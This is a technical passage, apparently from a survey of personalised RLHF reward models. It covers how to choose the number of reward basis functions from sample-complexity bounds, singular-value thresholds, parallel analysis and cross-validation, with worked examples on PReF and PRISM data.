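The approximation is too optimistic when n is small. If ten choices were coin flips, there would be a 50% chance that some set of five weights reproduced them all. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so there is no finite estimate. PReF prevents this by penalising large weights. On the Attributes dataset it used K = 8, so a user who had given five answers had made fewer comparisons than there were weights to fit. Responses chosen with the fitted weights still beat the initial model's responses 77% of the time, and this rose to 83% with ten answers and 85% with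 20. The penalty weakens the trade-off between K and n, so 4K/n is best read as the loss from fitting the weights without a penalty.

### The best K for prediction

A direction's signal variance is its squared contribution to the log-odds, averaged over users and response pairs. This equals the direction's squared singular value divided by the number of entries in the matrix of reward differences. Leaving the direction out of a model raises the average squared error by the signal variance. Including it raises the error by about 4/n instead, so the direction is worth keeping when its signal variance is greater than 4/n.

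In this example, the population has six directions, with signal variances of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. The basis is known exactly, so the only estimation error comes from the new user's weights. The table gives the expected squared error in log-odds for users with 10, 40 and 100 comparisons.

| K | Signal left out | Total error, n = 10 | Total error, n = 40 | Total error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
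| 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.41 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.03 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The thresholds are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.04, and the best values of K are 2, 4 and 5, respectively. All six directions are real, but a model that uses all of them predicts best only when n is greater than 133. With ten comparisons, a model with the correct rank of 6 predicts worse than one with K = 0, which gives every response pair a probability of 0.5.

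The best K for prediction can therefore be lower than the true rank, and it depends on the number of comparisons per user. A developer who chooses K when users have ten comparisons each may find it too small when the same users have 100. Two studies of the same population can correctly recommend different values of K if they collect different numbers of comparisons per user.

The error also changes little near its minimum. At n = 40, it is 0.51, 0.49 and 0.53 for K = 3, 4 and 5. At n = 100, the largest difference between K = 4, 5 and 6 is 0.02. For choices close to even, the expected loss in log-likelihood per comparison is about one eighth of the squared error. Using K = 3 instead of K = 4 at n = 40 would therefore increase this loss by about 0.0025, while a model that always predicts 0.5 has a total loss of 0.693. Choosing a K slightly too large or too small does little harm here, but for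 the same reason the data contain little evidence about which K is best.

The number of seen users matters as well when the basis has to be estimated. Dividing the number of free parameters by the total number of comparisons gives a rough cost for seen users of

(4/n)(1 + D/N)

for each extra function, provided that K is small and there are more comparisons than parameters. Suppose that D = 4,096 and every seen user provides 40 comparisons. With 643 users, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.74 and the best K for the six-direction population falls from 4 to 1. With 10,000 users the best K is 3, and with 100,000 it is 4 again. This calculation overstates the cost if most of the embedding's directions hardly matter, but it shows why recruiting more people can justify a larger K even if nobody answers more questions.

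### Sample-complexity results

A sample-complexity result gives the number of comparisons sufficient or necessary to reach a given error. Negahban and colleagues prove one for a table of rewards without embeddings. For any K, their error bound splits into the error in estimating the K strongest patterns and a term proportional to the sum of the remaining singular values. Like Lu and Negahban, they penalise the sum of the singular values, so K appears only in the analysis and the researcher doesn't have to choose it.

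If the true table has rank K, with N users and M items, the total number of comparisons has to grow roughly as

K(N + M) log(N + M)

to make the error small. The table has K(N + M) − K² degrees of freedom, so the sufficient number is larger only by a logarithmic factor. Negahban and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. Their lower limit on the typical error is proportional to √(KN/T), where T is the total number of comparisons.

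The proof assumes that each comparison comes from a randomly chosen user and an independently drawn pair of items. It allows items to fall into groups, such as cars and phones, that users never compare with one another. Users likewise don't compare responses to different prompts, so this part of the theorem also applies to language models. The dependence on M does not carry over, because M grows with every new response.

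The bound also grows with the size of the rewards. If no reward is larger than α in absolute value, the bound contains a factor of about e^(2α), which is roughly 9.5 when α = 1 and 22,000 when α = 5. Negahban and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the proof, since the error in their simulations grew at most linearly with α. The bound is therefore useful for judging the dependence on K, N and M, but not for calculating how many comparisons to collect.

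Real preferences probably have many weak patterns rather than an exact rank, so the guaranteed error falls more slowly as comparisons are added. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons with an exact rank, but can take 16 times as many if the only restriction is a limit on the sum of the singular values.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse the form w_u · φ(x, y) with a basis computed from an embedding. (This is a different group from the one behind *Preference Completion*.) They bound the gap between the expected reward of a target policy, such as the best one for a user, and that of a policy trained on the estimated reward. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a regularisation term, the square of the gap for a linear basis is at most

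K²(D + N)/(Nn) + K/n.

The DK²/(Nn) in the first term comes from learning the basis, and it shrinks as more users contribute. With a large population, the remaining error is of order K²/n, so the guarantee requires the comparisons per user to grow as K². Park and colleagues' lower limit on the gap is proportional to √(K/n), so the number per user must grow at least in proportion to K. They leave open which of the two rates is correct. Without a shared basis, the comparisons needed per user would grow with D, so either rate requires far fewer when K is small.

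The result for a new user has nearly the same form, and it depends on four main assumptions:

- The true rewards have exactly the assumed form, with K known in advance.
- The seen users' weights are spread over all K directions. More precisely, the smallest squared singular value of the weight matrix has to be at least of order N/K.
- The basis is unique up to a rotation, in the sense that two bases giving nearly the same rewards must themselves be nearly the same.
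- There are enough comparisons to estimate how the basis scores vary together. For a linear basis, this takes a number of the order of D.

The spread assumption is the hardest to reconcile with choosing K. In the six-direction example, the strongest direction has 33 times the signal variance of the weakest. As a researcher adds weaker directions, the weights become less evenly spread and the constants hidden in the bound get worse. If K is higher than the true number of directions, the seen users' true weights can't span all K directions, so the assumption fails. The theorem gives the amount of data needed when K is already correct, so it can't be used to find K.

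The training data also need to cover the responses that the target policy would produce. The bound multiplies the error by a coefficient that measures this coverage. A reward model can accurately predict choices between responses in its dataset and still be inaccurate for the new responses that policy training encourages.

Park and colleagues also consider giving one reward function to each cluster of similar users. More clusters reduce the mismatch between users and their shared function but increase the estimation error, the same trade-off as with K. The guarantee is weaker than for individual weights, because the part of the gap caused by limited data falls only with the fourth root of n.

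For users with known characteristics, Lee and colleagues obtain a gap proportional to

√((d + D)K/T),

where d is the number of characteristics and T is again the total number of comparisons. Without the low-rank assumption, the expression inside the root would be dD/T. With 20 characteristics, an embedding width of 4,096 and K = 3, the numerator falls from 81,920 to 12,348. The rate contains no separate cost for each user's weights, because the model calculates them from the characteristics.

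Lee and colleagues' theorem assumes bounded rewards and data in which every combination of characteristics and embedding features varies. It also requires their algorithm to start close enough to the true matrix. They suggest starting from the best fit without a rank limit, which is close to the truth when the sample is large. But that means estimating all dD parameters well, which the low-rank assumption is supposed to make unnecessary, so the theorem is less helpful for small samples than its rate suggests. The estimation error also grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value, which is another reason a weak direction takes more data than a strong one.

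Their simulations used 20 user characteristics, 29 response features and between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. A full matrix has 580 parameters, compared with 48 at rank 1, 138 at rank 3 and 220 at rank 5. The low-rank method had the smallest gap at all three ranks. Its gap was almost zero at rank 1, and its advantage over methods without a rank limit narrowed as the rank rose. The true matrices had exactly the low rank that the method assumes, so the simulations test how much data the method saves, but not whether people's preferences are low-rank.

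Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, relax the requirement that all users share a basis of reward functions. They start from an initial reward model and add a correction BW_u to one of its parameter matrices for each user u. All users share B, which has k columns, but each user has a separate W_u with k rows. The adapter rank k is different from K, the number of weights in w_u in the model w_u · φ(x, y). If W_u has 4,096 columns, setting k = 8 gives each user 32,768 personal parameters, compared with eight weights when K = 8.

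The extra flexibility means the true corrections don't have to share a low-rank structure exactly, but the guarantee then includes a bias term that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are. More comparisons reduce the estimation error, but not the error from preferences that the shared B can't express. On Reddit TL;DR, the method predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama-3 8B and 66.93% with GPT-J 6B, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best earlier methods tested. These gains of 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points are small, and they don't show how prediction changes with K, because the personal part of the model has a different form.

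### PReF's results for different values of K

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the trade-off by varying K on the augmented version of PRISM, with 40 comparisons per user. ROC AUC improved as K increased, with diminishing returns beyond K = 6, and they report no decline at higher values. They used K = 6 in their other PRISM experiments, which also matches an elbow in the singular values.

By the calculation above, with 40 comparisons, each additional function adds 0.1 to the squared error in log-odds. Adding a direction with a signal variance of about 0.1 would leave the total error roughly unchanged, so a curve that levels off is consistent with a few more real but weak directions. If the extra functions captured nothing and the weights had no penalty, ten of them would add about 1 to the squared error, and performance should fall. PReF penalises large weights, which may explain why its performance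 didn't fall. ROC AUC also depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it can miss errors in their size. The plateau therefore doesn't show that there are exactly six dimensions.

The simulated data were also unusually favourable to a larger K. The preferences depend on how one language model, GPT-4o, simulates the participants. Shenfeld and colleagues selected controversial prompts and used another model to rewrite responses to suit randomly chosen users, which probably made the disagreements stronger than in ordinary conversations. They also generated about 110,000 choices with overlap between users, whereas LoRe's training set for the original PRISM data has about 2,470 choices and no overlap. PReF's result is therefore weak evidence that the original data could support six functions.

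## Choosing the number from singular values

On the augmented PRISM data, PReF gained little from going beyond six functions, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that an elbow in the singular values of the training labels falls in the same place. If the two generally agree, a developer can set K from the recorded choices before fitting any reward model. This requires a rule for deciding which singular values to count and labels that accurately reflect people's rewards.

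### From choices to singular values

The procedure starts with a table of N users by M response pairs, where a cell is 1 if the user chose the first response and −1 if the user chose the second. If P is the probability of choosing the first, the cell has mean 2P − 1 and variance 4P(1 − P). The table is therefore the sum of a matrix of these means, which represent systematic preferences, and a matrix of noise. When choices are close to even, the noise in each cell has a variance of about 1. A singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, and K is the number of patterns whose singular values exceed a cutoff.

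Most real tables have many blanks, which analysts usually fill with zeros. If a random fraction q of the cells has labels, this multiplies each cell's expected value by q. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by dividing the recorded entries by q. The correction multiplies every singular value by the same number, so it doesn't change which ones are large relative to the rest.

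Suppose 100 users judge the same 1,000 pairs, and four unrelated patterns affect their choices. Everyone shares a preference for accuracy, while tastes in length, formality and humour vary and average to zero across the users. The table gives each pattern's shift, which is the root mean square of its effect on the choice probability. A shift of 0.08 typically moves a choice probability of 0.5 to 0.58 or 0.42.

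| Pattern | Shift in probability | Singular value without noise | Singular value with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (shared) | 0.15 | 94.9 | 100.6 |
| Length | 0.08 | 50.6 | 60.8 |
| Formality | 0.05 | 31.6 | 46.9 |
| Humour | 0.02 | 12.6 | lost in the noise |

The last column uses a large-matrix formula from *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013), with a noise variance of 1 in every cell. Noise alone produces singular values up to about √N + √M, or 41.6. The values listed after 46.9 are therefore about 41, 41 and 40, and they fall slowly from there.

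### Where to cut

The simplest method is to plot the values in decreasing order and look for the elbow, where a steep fall turns into a gentle slope. Raymond Cattell proposed it in 1966 as the scree test. In the example the drops are about 40, 14 and 6, and then less than 1. One analyst might put the elbow after formality and keep three patterns, while another might put it after length and keep two. Gavish and Donoho point out that cutting at the elbow is roughly the same as cutting at the edge of the noise, which gives the method some justification. But *Dynamic Factor Models* (2023) calls the scree test "often decried", and there have been several attempts to replace the analyst's eye with a calculation. One by Alexei Onatski, which *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) describes in the context of test answers, compares the drop at the suspected elbow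 with a prediction from the next four eigenvalues. (Eigenvalues here are the squares of the singular values, up to a scale factor.)

A ratio rule doesn't require a plot. It divides each singular value by the next, σ_k / σ_(k+1), for every k up to a preset maximum, and selects the k with the largest ratio. *Robust high dimensional factor models with applications to statistical machine learning* (2018) credits the rule to Lam and Yao (2012) and to Ahn and Horenstein (2013). The noise level cancels in the ratio, so the analyst doesn't have to know it. *Identifying the number of factors from singular values* (2014) proves this for a version that uses time series, although that version finds only the factors that rise above the noise.

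In the example, the ratios are 1.65, 1.30 and 1.14, followed by values close to 1. The largest comes directly after the shared preference for accuracy, so the rule returns K = 1. In this form, the rule also can't return zero, even if every choice was a coin flip. Its guarantees depend on a clear gap after the true number of dimensions. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a theorem for an outlier-resistant version, which requires, among other conditions, that the errors in the eigenvalues are small compared with the gap after the K-th. If the K-th eigenvalue is 1.5 times the next one, the errors can be at most 5% of that next eigenvalue.

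Gavish and Donoho set the cut from the size of the noise instead. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each cell, and let β = N/M, with the table turned so that N is no larger than M. Their threshold is

λ(β) × s√M, where λ(β) = √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))).

For a square table, λ is 4/√3, or about 2.31. For the example, β is 0.1 and λ is 1.58, so the threshold is 50.0 and the rule keeps accuracy and length. If the noise level is unknown, the analyst can use 1.61 times the median singular value as the threshold, because most singular values come from noise.

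The threshold is higher than the edge of the noise, which is at 41.6, so it removes formality even though formality is visible. Gavish and Donoho designed it to minimise the squared error of the reconstructed matrix, and the estimate of a pattern that barely rises above the noise is badly distorted. By their formulas, the estimated formality pattern would have a cosine of 0.90 with the users' true weights but only 0.67 with the true scores of the pairs. Adding it to the reconstruction produces 40% more squared error than leaving it out. The rule therefore counts the patterns that are worth reconstructing as they stand, which may be fewer than the patterns that exist or are visible.

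Sourav Chatterjee had earlier proposed a single threshold of 2.02s√M for tables of every shape. It applies to a wider range of noise, including network models whose entries are all zeros and ones, which resemble preference labels in that respect. In the example it equals 63.9 and keeps only accuracy. Gavish and Donoho show that their threshold never gives a higher error than Chatterjee's in their setting, which assumes the same noise in every cell.

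### Comparison with shuffled data

Parallel analysis finds the noise level by experiment. John Horn introduced it in 1965, and Buja and Eyuboglu described the common shuffling version in 1992. For each response pair, the analyst randomly reassigns the labels among the users. This preserves how many people chose each response but breaks any connection between one person's choices on different pairs. The analyst shuffles several times and computes the singular values each time. If the largest real singular value is above a chosen percentile of the largest shuffled values, the analyst keeps the first dimension. The analyst then compares the second-largest values in the same way, and continues until a real value is not above the percentile.

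The algorithm in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) uses 19 shuffles by default and keeps a pattern only if its singular value is larger in the real table than in every shuffled one. If the data are pure noise, each of the 20 tables is equally likely to have the largest value, so the real one has a 5% chance of passing. Comparing with shuffled data can be much stricter than using a fixed cutoff, such as the older rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analyses language models' scores on six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, but the 95th percentile in the shuffled data was 1.92.

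For preferences, the analyst has to subtract each pair's average label before shuffling. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains that shuffling within columns can't remove a pattern that is the same in every row. In the example, the preference for accuracy would remain after every shuffle, so the shuffled tables would also have a largest singular value of about 100, and the procedure could stop immediately and return zero. After centring, the shuffled values reach about 42, and the values for length and formality are above that. The procedure therefore returns 2, the number of visible ways in which users differ from the average. The shared preference for accuracy adds a third dimension.

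Dobriban reports that parallel analysis and its variants did best in Peres-Neto and colleagues' comparison of 20 methods. He also proves that parallel analysis finds sufficiently large factors under certain conditions, including that the table is large and each factor affects more than a few columns. A strong factor can hide a weaker one, an effect he calls shadowing, because shuffling turns the strong factor into extra noise. In his simulation with 500 rows, 300 columns and two factors, the method found both factors when their strengths were similar. It began to miss the weaker one when the other was about four times as strong, and missed it consistently at about six times.

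With ±1 labels, shadowing is limited because the shuffled labels can't have a variance above 1, but it can still matter when people choose decisively. If differences between users explain half of the variance in a table of this size, the singular values from real noise reach only 29.4, while those from the shuffled labels reach about 41.6. Parallel analysis would reject patterns with singular values between those levels, even though they are detectable in principle.

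### The weakest visible pattern

All four rules have trouble with humour, because its singular value merges with those of the noise. Gavish and Donoho give the point at which this happens. A pattern separates from the noise only if its singular value without noise is greater than

s(NM)^(1/4).

With 100 users, 1,000 pairs and s = 1, this is 17.8. Dividing by √(NM), which is 316, gives a root-mean-square effect of 0.056 on the average label. The average label is 2P − 1, so the shift in probability is half as large, about 0.03. Weaker patterns don't produce a singular value separate from the rest, so they can't be found with an elbow, a ratio or a threshold.

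Now suppose that only a tenth of the cells have labels. Filling the blanks with zeros multiplies the pattern by 0.1, but the standard deviation of the noise only falls to √0.1, or 0.32. The smallest visible shift therefore rises by a factor of √10, to about 0.09. In general it is

1 / (2√q (NM)^(1/4)).

At this density, neither formality nor length would be visible in the singular values, even though the same people with the same tastes made the choices. Halving the smallest visible shift takes 16 times as many users if the number of pairs and the density stay the same.

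To pass Gavish and Donoho's threshold, a pattern needs a shift of about 0.06 when every cell has a label and 0.18 when a tenth of the cells do. The parameter count gives nearly the same requirement. By that count, an extra function adds an error of roughly (4/n)(1 + D/N). In a table without embeddings, each pair needs its own score, so D becomes M. With n = M = 1,000 and N = 100, the added error is 0.044 in squared log-odds, which corresponds to a shift of 0.05.

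These limits describe tables that keep growing while the number of patterns stays fixed, and they assume that noise is independent and equally large in every cell. They are only approximate for a finite table, where the transition is gradual. Gavish and Donoho found that their error formulas worked reasonably well in simulations with small matrices, including some with ±1 noise. The formulas became inaccurate with four patterns in a 50 × 50 matrix, and when the cut was close to the edge of the noise. Their ±1 noise was independent of the signal, whereas the noise in a preference label depends on P.

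### Tables without overlap

The original PRISM data fail a more basic requirement, because no two participants judged the same pair. Let A be the table of ±1 labels with zeros for the blanks. Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ. The entry of AAᵀ for users u and v is

Σ A_ui A_vi,

summed over the pairs i. A pair contributes to this sum only if both users judged it. If every pair has a single judge, all the entries off the diagonal are zero. The diagonal entry for user u is the number of labels from that user, n_u, because 1² and (−1)² are both 1. The singular values are therefore the square roots of the users' label counts.

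If five users give 16, 9, 4, 4 and 1 labels, the singular values are 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 whatever they choose, even if they choose at random. The ratio rule always returns K = 4 here, because the largest relative drop is from 2 to 1.

Parallel analysis also fails when each pair has only one judge, and how it fails depends on how the analyst shuffles the table. If the shuffle moves blanks as well as labels, it evens out the number of answers per user, so one user's unusually large number of answers can be mistaken for a dimension. If it moves labels only among the people who judged the same pair, the shuffled table is identical to the real one, so no pattern can pass the test and the procedure returns zero dimensions. Centring each pair's labels doesn't help either, because the average is the single judge's own label, and subtracting it leaves only zeros.

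A low-rank reward model can still be fitted to such data. LoRe computes its basis from an embedding, so it can learn from two people who judged similar responses to similar prompts. The label table has a separate, unrelated column for each pair and doesn't include the text, so without overlap it contains no evidence of how one person's tastes relate to another's.

This is why Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o label an augmented version of PRISM. They took an existing response to each of 2,262 prompts. Following the earlier PERSONA protocol, they had a language model criticise each response from the point of view of a randomly chosen participant and then revise it. They paired each original with its revision and showed GPT-4o the pair in both orders to offset any bias towards one position.

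When 50 simulated users judge each pair, the labels fill about 3% of the table. On average, a simulated user labels about 75 pairs, and two users have between two and three labeled pairs in common. These labels are sparse, but they are enough for the singular values to carry information about the simulated users' shared tastes.

### What PReF's elbow can show

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted the 50 largest singular values of the training labels and proposed the elbow as a heuristic that could reduce the need to try many values of K. The training set contains about 1,200 users and 1,810 pairs (80% of each), with ±1 labels in 3.3% of the cells. At that size and density, the smallest visible shift in choice probability would be about 7 percentage points. The elbow therefore can't reveal tastes that typically move choices by 5 percentage points, however many such tastes there are.

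The coding of the labels also affects the singular values. PReF's table uses 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, and the published algorithm calls for a singular value decomposition "or an approximation for sparse matrices". If the approximation treats blanks as zeros, a choice of the second response looks the same as no choice. The smallest visible shift then rises from 0.07 to 0.10. The table also gains a large pattern unrelated to taste, because its average entry is above zero. Even if every choice were a coin flip, the first singular value would be about 25, while the noise would reach only about 10. An elbow at six could then reflect five patterns in people's choices and one created by the coding.

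Uneven noise can create further patterns. The largest singular value of a table is never smaller than the length of its longest row. In a table of 100 users and 1,000 pairs with a tenth of the cells labelled, the largest singular value from noise should be about 13.2, and Gavish and Donoho's threshold is 15.8. But a user who labelled 300 pairs has a row of length √300, or 17.3, which adds a dimension to the count even if all 300 choices were random. Shuffling labels only among the people who judged each pair guards against this, because the shuffled tables contain the same long row.

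PReF's sampling gave each pair the same number of judges and each user a fairly similar number of labels, so long rows are probably not a serious problem there. Shared errors are more of a concern because GPT-4o simulated every participant, and if it misread a response, it may have made the same mistake for many of them. None of the four rules can distinguish mistakes that recur across users from a preference.

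### Dimensions created by the logistic curve

Even with perfect data, the choice probabilities can have more dimensions than the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference x gives the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−x)) = ½ + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 − …

for differences smaller than π in absolute value. Suppose that the rewards have a single dimension, so that x = w_u d_i, where w_u is the user's weight and d_i is the difference between the scores of the two responses in pair i. The term x/4 is one pattern, with user weights w_u. The term x³/48 is another, with user weights w_u³. If the weights are all 1 or −1, as in the two-camp example, then w_u³ equals w_u and the patterns merge into one. Otherwise they are different patterns, and the table of probabilities needs more than one dimension.

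For example, let half of the users have a weight of 1 and half a weight of 3, and let the responses differ by 1 in half of the pairs and by 3 in the other half. The reward differences are 1, 3, 3 and 9, which form a table of rank 1. The choice probabilities are 0.73, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9999. After subtracting ½, this table has rank 2, because the curve flattens out and users with a weight of 3 can't always be three times as far from an even choice as users with a weight of 1. The second pattern has a shift of 0.05. With 100 users and 1,000 pairs it would be visible, since the limit is about 0.03 and the noise is smaller than usual when choices are this decisive. An analyst would therefore count two dimensions, although the rewards have only one.

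The effect is much weaker when preferences are mild. With weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and differences of 0.5 and 1.5, the second pattern has a shift of 0.007, which would be too small to distinguish from the noise. But in a full table of 10,000 users and 10,000 pairs, the smallest visible shift is 0.005, so the extra dimension would appear. More data can therefore increase the number of dimensions found even if people's preferences stay the same.

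The number of possible extra patterns grows quickly with K, because cubing a sum of K terms produces up to K(K + 1)(K + 2)/6 different products, which is 4 for K = 2 and 56 for K = 6. Most will usually be weak, but together they can turn a sharp elbow into a gradual slope. Shenfeld and colleagues note that applying the inverse of the logistic function to the true probabilities would recover a matrix with the rank of the rewards. This doesn't work on single labels, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. PReF's later maximum-likelihood fit accounts for the curve, but the elbow is computed from the labels without that correction.

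### Strong patterns and useful ones

A large singular value means that a pattern explains a lot of the variation in the table. The pattern may be a preference that everyone shares, which a pooled reward model would already capture. In the example, accuracy has by far the largest singular value, but it doesn't help distinguish one user from another.

The best K for prediction also rises with the number of comparisons each new user answers, but the elbow doesn't change, because it depends only on the training labels. PReF's sweep over K used 40 comparisons per user, so the best K might not match the elbow for users who answer only five.

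PReF's Attributes data would allow a more informative test, because every user judged the same response pairs and the seven pairs of opposed traits are known. The smallest visible shift in its table of 84 users by 100 response pairs is about 0.05. An analyst could check whether the elbow falls near seven and whether it still agrees with the best K when users answer fewer questions.

An experiment with film ratings gives a less encouraging result. Ameri, Bose and Soltanalian (2019), in *Comprehensive Personalized Ranking Using One-Bit Comparison Data*, converted about 600 ratings that 40 users gave to 60 films into comparisons. They fitted a low-rank rating matrix at a range of ranks and, for each rank r, examined the r-th largest singular value, both on its own and divided by the largest. They expected this value to drop sharply once r exceeded the true rank, and found the knee at rank 20.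 Yet the number of comparisons that the fitted matrix got wrong hardly changed from rank 10 onwards, even though these were the same comparisons used for fitting. A 40-by-60 matrix of rank 20 has 1,600 free parameters, more than twice the number of ratings.

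## Choosing the number by predicting held-out comparisons

The error count in the film experiment can't show that K is too large, because a larger K can always fit the training data at least as well. Cross-validation hides some of the comparisons, fits the model with several values of K, and selects the K that best predicts the hidden ones. It tests the reward model itself, so unlike the singular values of the labels, the result reflects the embedding, the constraints on the weights and any penalty.

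### The procedure

1. Set aside a test set that plays no part in choosing K.
2. Divide the remaining comparisons into F groups of similar size, known as folds.
3. For each candidate K and each fold, fit the basis and the user weights to the other F − 1 folds, and score the predictions for the fold left out.
4. Average each K's scores over the folds and select the K with the best average.
5. Refit the model with that K on everything outside the test set, and score it once on the test set.

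Five-fold cross-validation with six candidates takes 30 fits. A single validation set takes only six, but the scores are noisier. The candidates should include a pooled reward, because otherwise the procedure has to select some personalisation even if none helps.

The last step is needed because the winning validation score is usually too high. If six candidates are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best score will be on average about 1.3 standard deviations above the true value.

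### What to hold out

The hidden comparisons can involve familiar or new users, and familiar or new text. The best K can be different in each case.

| Held out | What training still includes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | The user's other choices, and other users' choices on the same pair | Predicting a known user's choice where others have already chosen |
| Response pairs | Other pairs from the same prompt, often with the same responses | Predicting a known user's choice between new pairings of familiar responses |
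| Whole prompts | The same users on other prompts | Predicting a known user's choice between answers to a new question |
| Whole users | Other users' choices on the same pairs | Predicting a new user's choice on familiar material |
| Users and prompts | Other users on other prompts | Predicting a new user's choice between answers to a new question |

A film service with a fixed catalogue can hold out individual labels. A chat assistant's users keep asking new questions, so its developer should hold out all the labels for some prompts, and all the labels from some users if the model has to work for new people.

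Splitting by label or pair lets the model score well by memorising. If a user preferred response A to B and B to C in the training data, a model can predict A over C without learning why the user prefers it. With more functions, the model can memorise more of the differences between users' orderings, so the K that scores best under this split can be too large for new prompts. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts in their synthetic population for this reason. They note that a trained model can memorise the winning responses, while an untrained baseline gains nothing from seeing them. In Community Alignment they held out whole conversation turns, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

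Shenfeld and colleagues divided both the users and the prompts, which gives four sets. The percentages follow from their 80–20 split in each direction.

| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training users | Training set, 64% | Validation set, 16% |
| New users | Calibration set, 16% | Test set, 4% |

The basis is fitted to the training set. Each new user's weights are then fitted to their answers in the calibration set, and the test set contains the same users' choices on prompts the model has not seen. In the augmented PRISM data, a new user has on average about 60 comparisons for calibration and 15 for testing.

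A K chosen on PReF's validation set would suit known users, whose weights come from about 60 training comparisons each. Shenfeld and colleagues instead measured PReF's published curve over K on new users, using the test set. If they also chose K = 6 from that curve, their later test results are too favourable, though probably only slightly, because the curve is nearly flat from K = 6 on.

### Choosing K for new users

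The best K depends on how many questions a new user answers, so validation should imitate that number. For each candidate K and a given n:

1. Fit the basis to the users outside the current fold, and fix it.
2. For each user in the fold, draw n comparisons at random and fit w_u to them.
3. Score the predictions for that user's remaining comparisons, using only prompts that were not among the n and did not help fit the basis.
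4. Repeat with new draws, and average over the draws, users and folds.

For users with n answers, a developer chooses the K with the best average. The basis doesn't depend on n, so the developer can reuse it for 5, 10 and 40 answers and repeat only the logistic regressions for the weights, which are quick.

In the six-direction example, a developer who validates with 40 comparisons per user would choose K = 4. For users who then answer only ten questions, the squared error would be 1.69, compared with 1.26 for K = 2. This would lower the log-likelihood by roughly 0.05 per comparison, about 20 times as much as choosing K = 3 instead of K = 4 would at n = 40.

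The n comparisons should also resemble the ones that new users will answer. PReF selects informative questions, so validating with the same number of random comparisons could lead to a K that is too small for its users.

Another choice is whether to average accuracy over users or over comparisons. Bose and colleagues compute each user's accuracy separately. Pooling all the comparisons makes users who answered many questions count for more. If those users also supplied more comparisons for fitting their weights, pooling tends to select a larger K than most users need.

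A model that gives every new user the average weights is also worth testing, because the fitted weights of Eldagla and colleagues didn't beat it on real data.

### Validation on the label table

Cross-validation can also work on the table of users and response pairs without any text. The difficulty is that a singular value decomposition needs a complete table, and hiding entries leaves holes in it. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, avoid this by hiding a whole block. They divide the rows and the columns into two groups each, which splits the table into four parts:

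- A, the hidden block, has the held-out users' choices on the held-out pairs.
- B has the held-out users' choices on the other pairs.
- C has the other users' choices on the held-out pairs.
- D has the other users' choices on the other pairs.

The prediction for the hidden block is

Â = B D_K⁺ C,

where D_K is the best rank-K approximation to D, and the superscript + denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the K patterns in D_K and ignores everything else. The researcher computes the squared error of this prediction, repeats the calculation until every block has been the hidden one, and selects the K with the smallest total.

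In the dripping-tap example, suppose we hide Chloe's reward of 0.5 for the manual extract. Her rewards for the other three responses are 0.5, 1 and 0, while Ana's are −1, 1 and 0 and Ben's are 1.4, 1 and 0. Chloe's three rewards are exactly 0.375 times Ana's plus 0.625 times Ben's. Ana and Ben give the manual 2 and −0.4, so with K = 2 the prediction for Chloe is 0.375 × 2 + 0.625 × (−0.4) = 0.5, which matches the hidden reward. With K = 1 the formula gives −0.49, which is further from the hidden reward than the K = 0 prediction of 0.

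Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact when the whole table has rank K, there is no noise, and D also has rank K. The condition on D is needed because a pattern can lie entirely in the hidden block. For example, if one user has an unusual taste that affects only one pair, nothing in the rest of the table predicts it, and rank 1 scores no better than rank 0.

Owen and Perry find that hiding a small block tends to lead to too many dimensions, and hiding a large block to too few. In their simulations, hiding half of the rows and half of the columns performed well. The retained table then has only a quarter of the cells, so weak patterns are harder to see. If the full table has 100 users and 1,000 pairs, the smallest visible shift rises from 0.028 to 0.040 by the earlier formula.

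PReF's four sets have the same layout, with the training set as D, the calibration set as B, the validation set as C and the test set as A. PReF doesn't need C for its predictions, because a network computes the scores of new pairs from their text. Bi-cross-validation doesn't use text, so it has to infer those scores from the other users' choices in C. If every pair has only one judge, any pair judged in A has a blank column in C. Filling the blanks with zeros makes every prediction zero for every K, so the method can't be used to choose K. The Attributes data would suit bi-cross-validation much better.

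Bi-cross-validation also works best when each pattern involves most users and most pairs. In *A Sparse SVD Method for High-dimensional Data*, Yang, Ma and Buja (2011) handle patterns confined to a few rows and columns by first selecting the part of the table with the strongest signal and then applying bi-cross-validation to it. Their selection rule is based on finding rows and columns with unusually large entries, so it wouldn't help with a complete table of ±1 labels, where every entry has the same absolute value.

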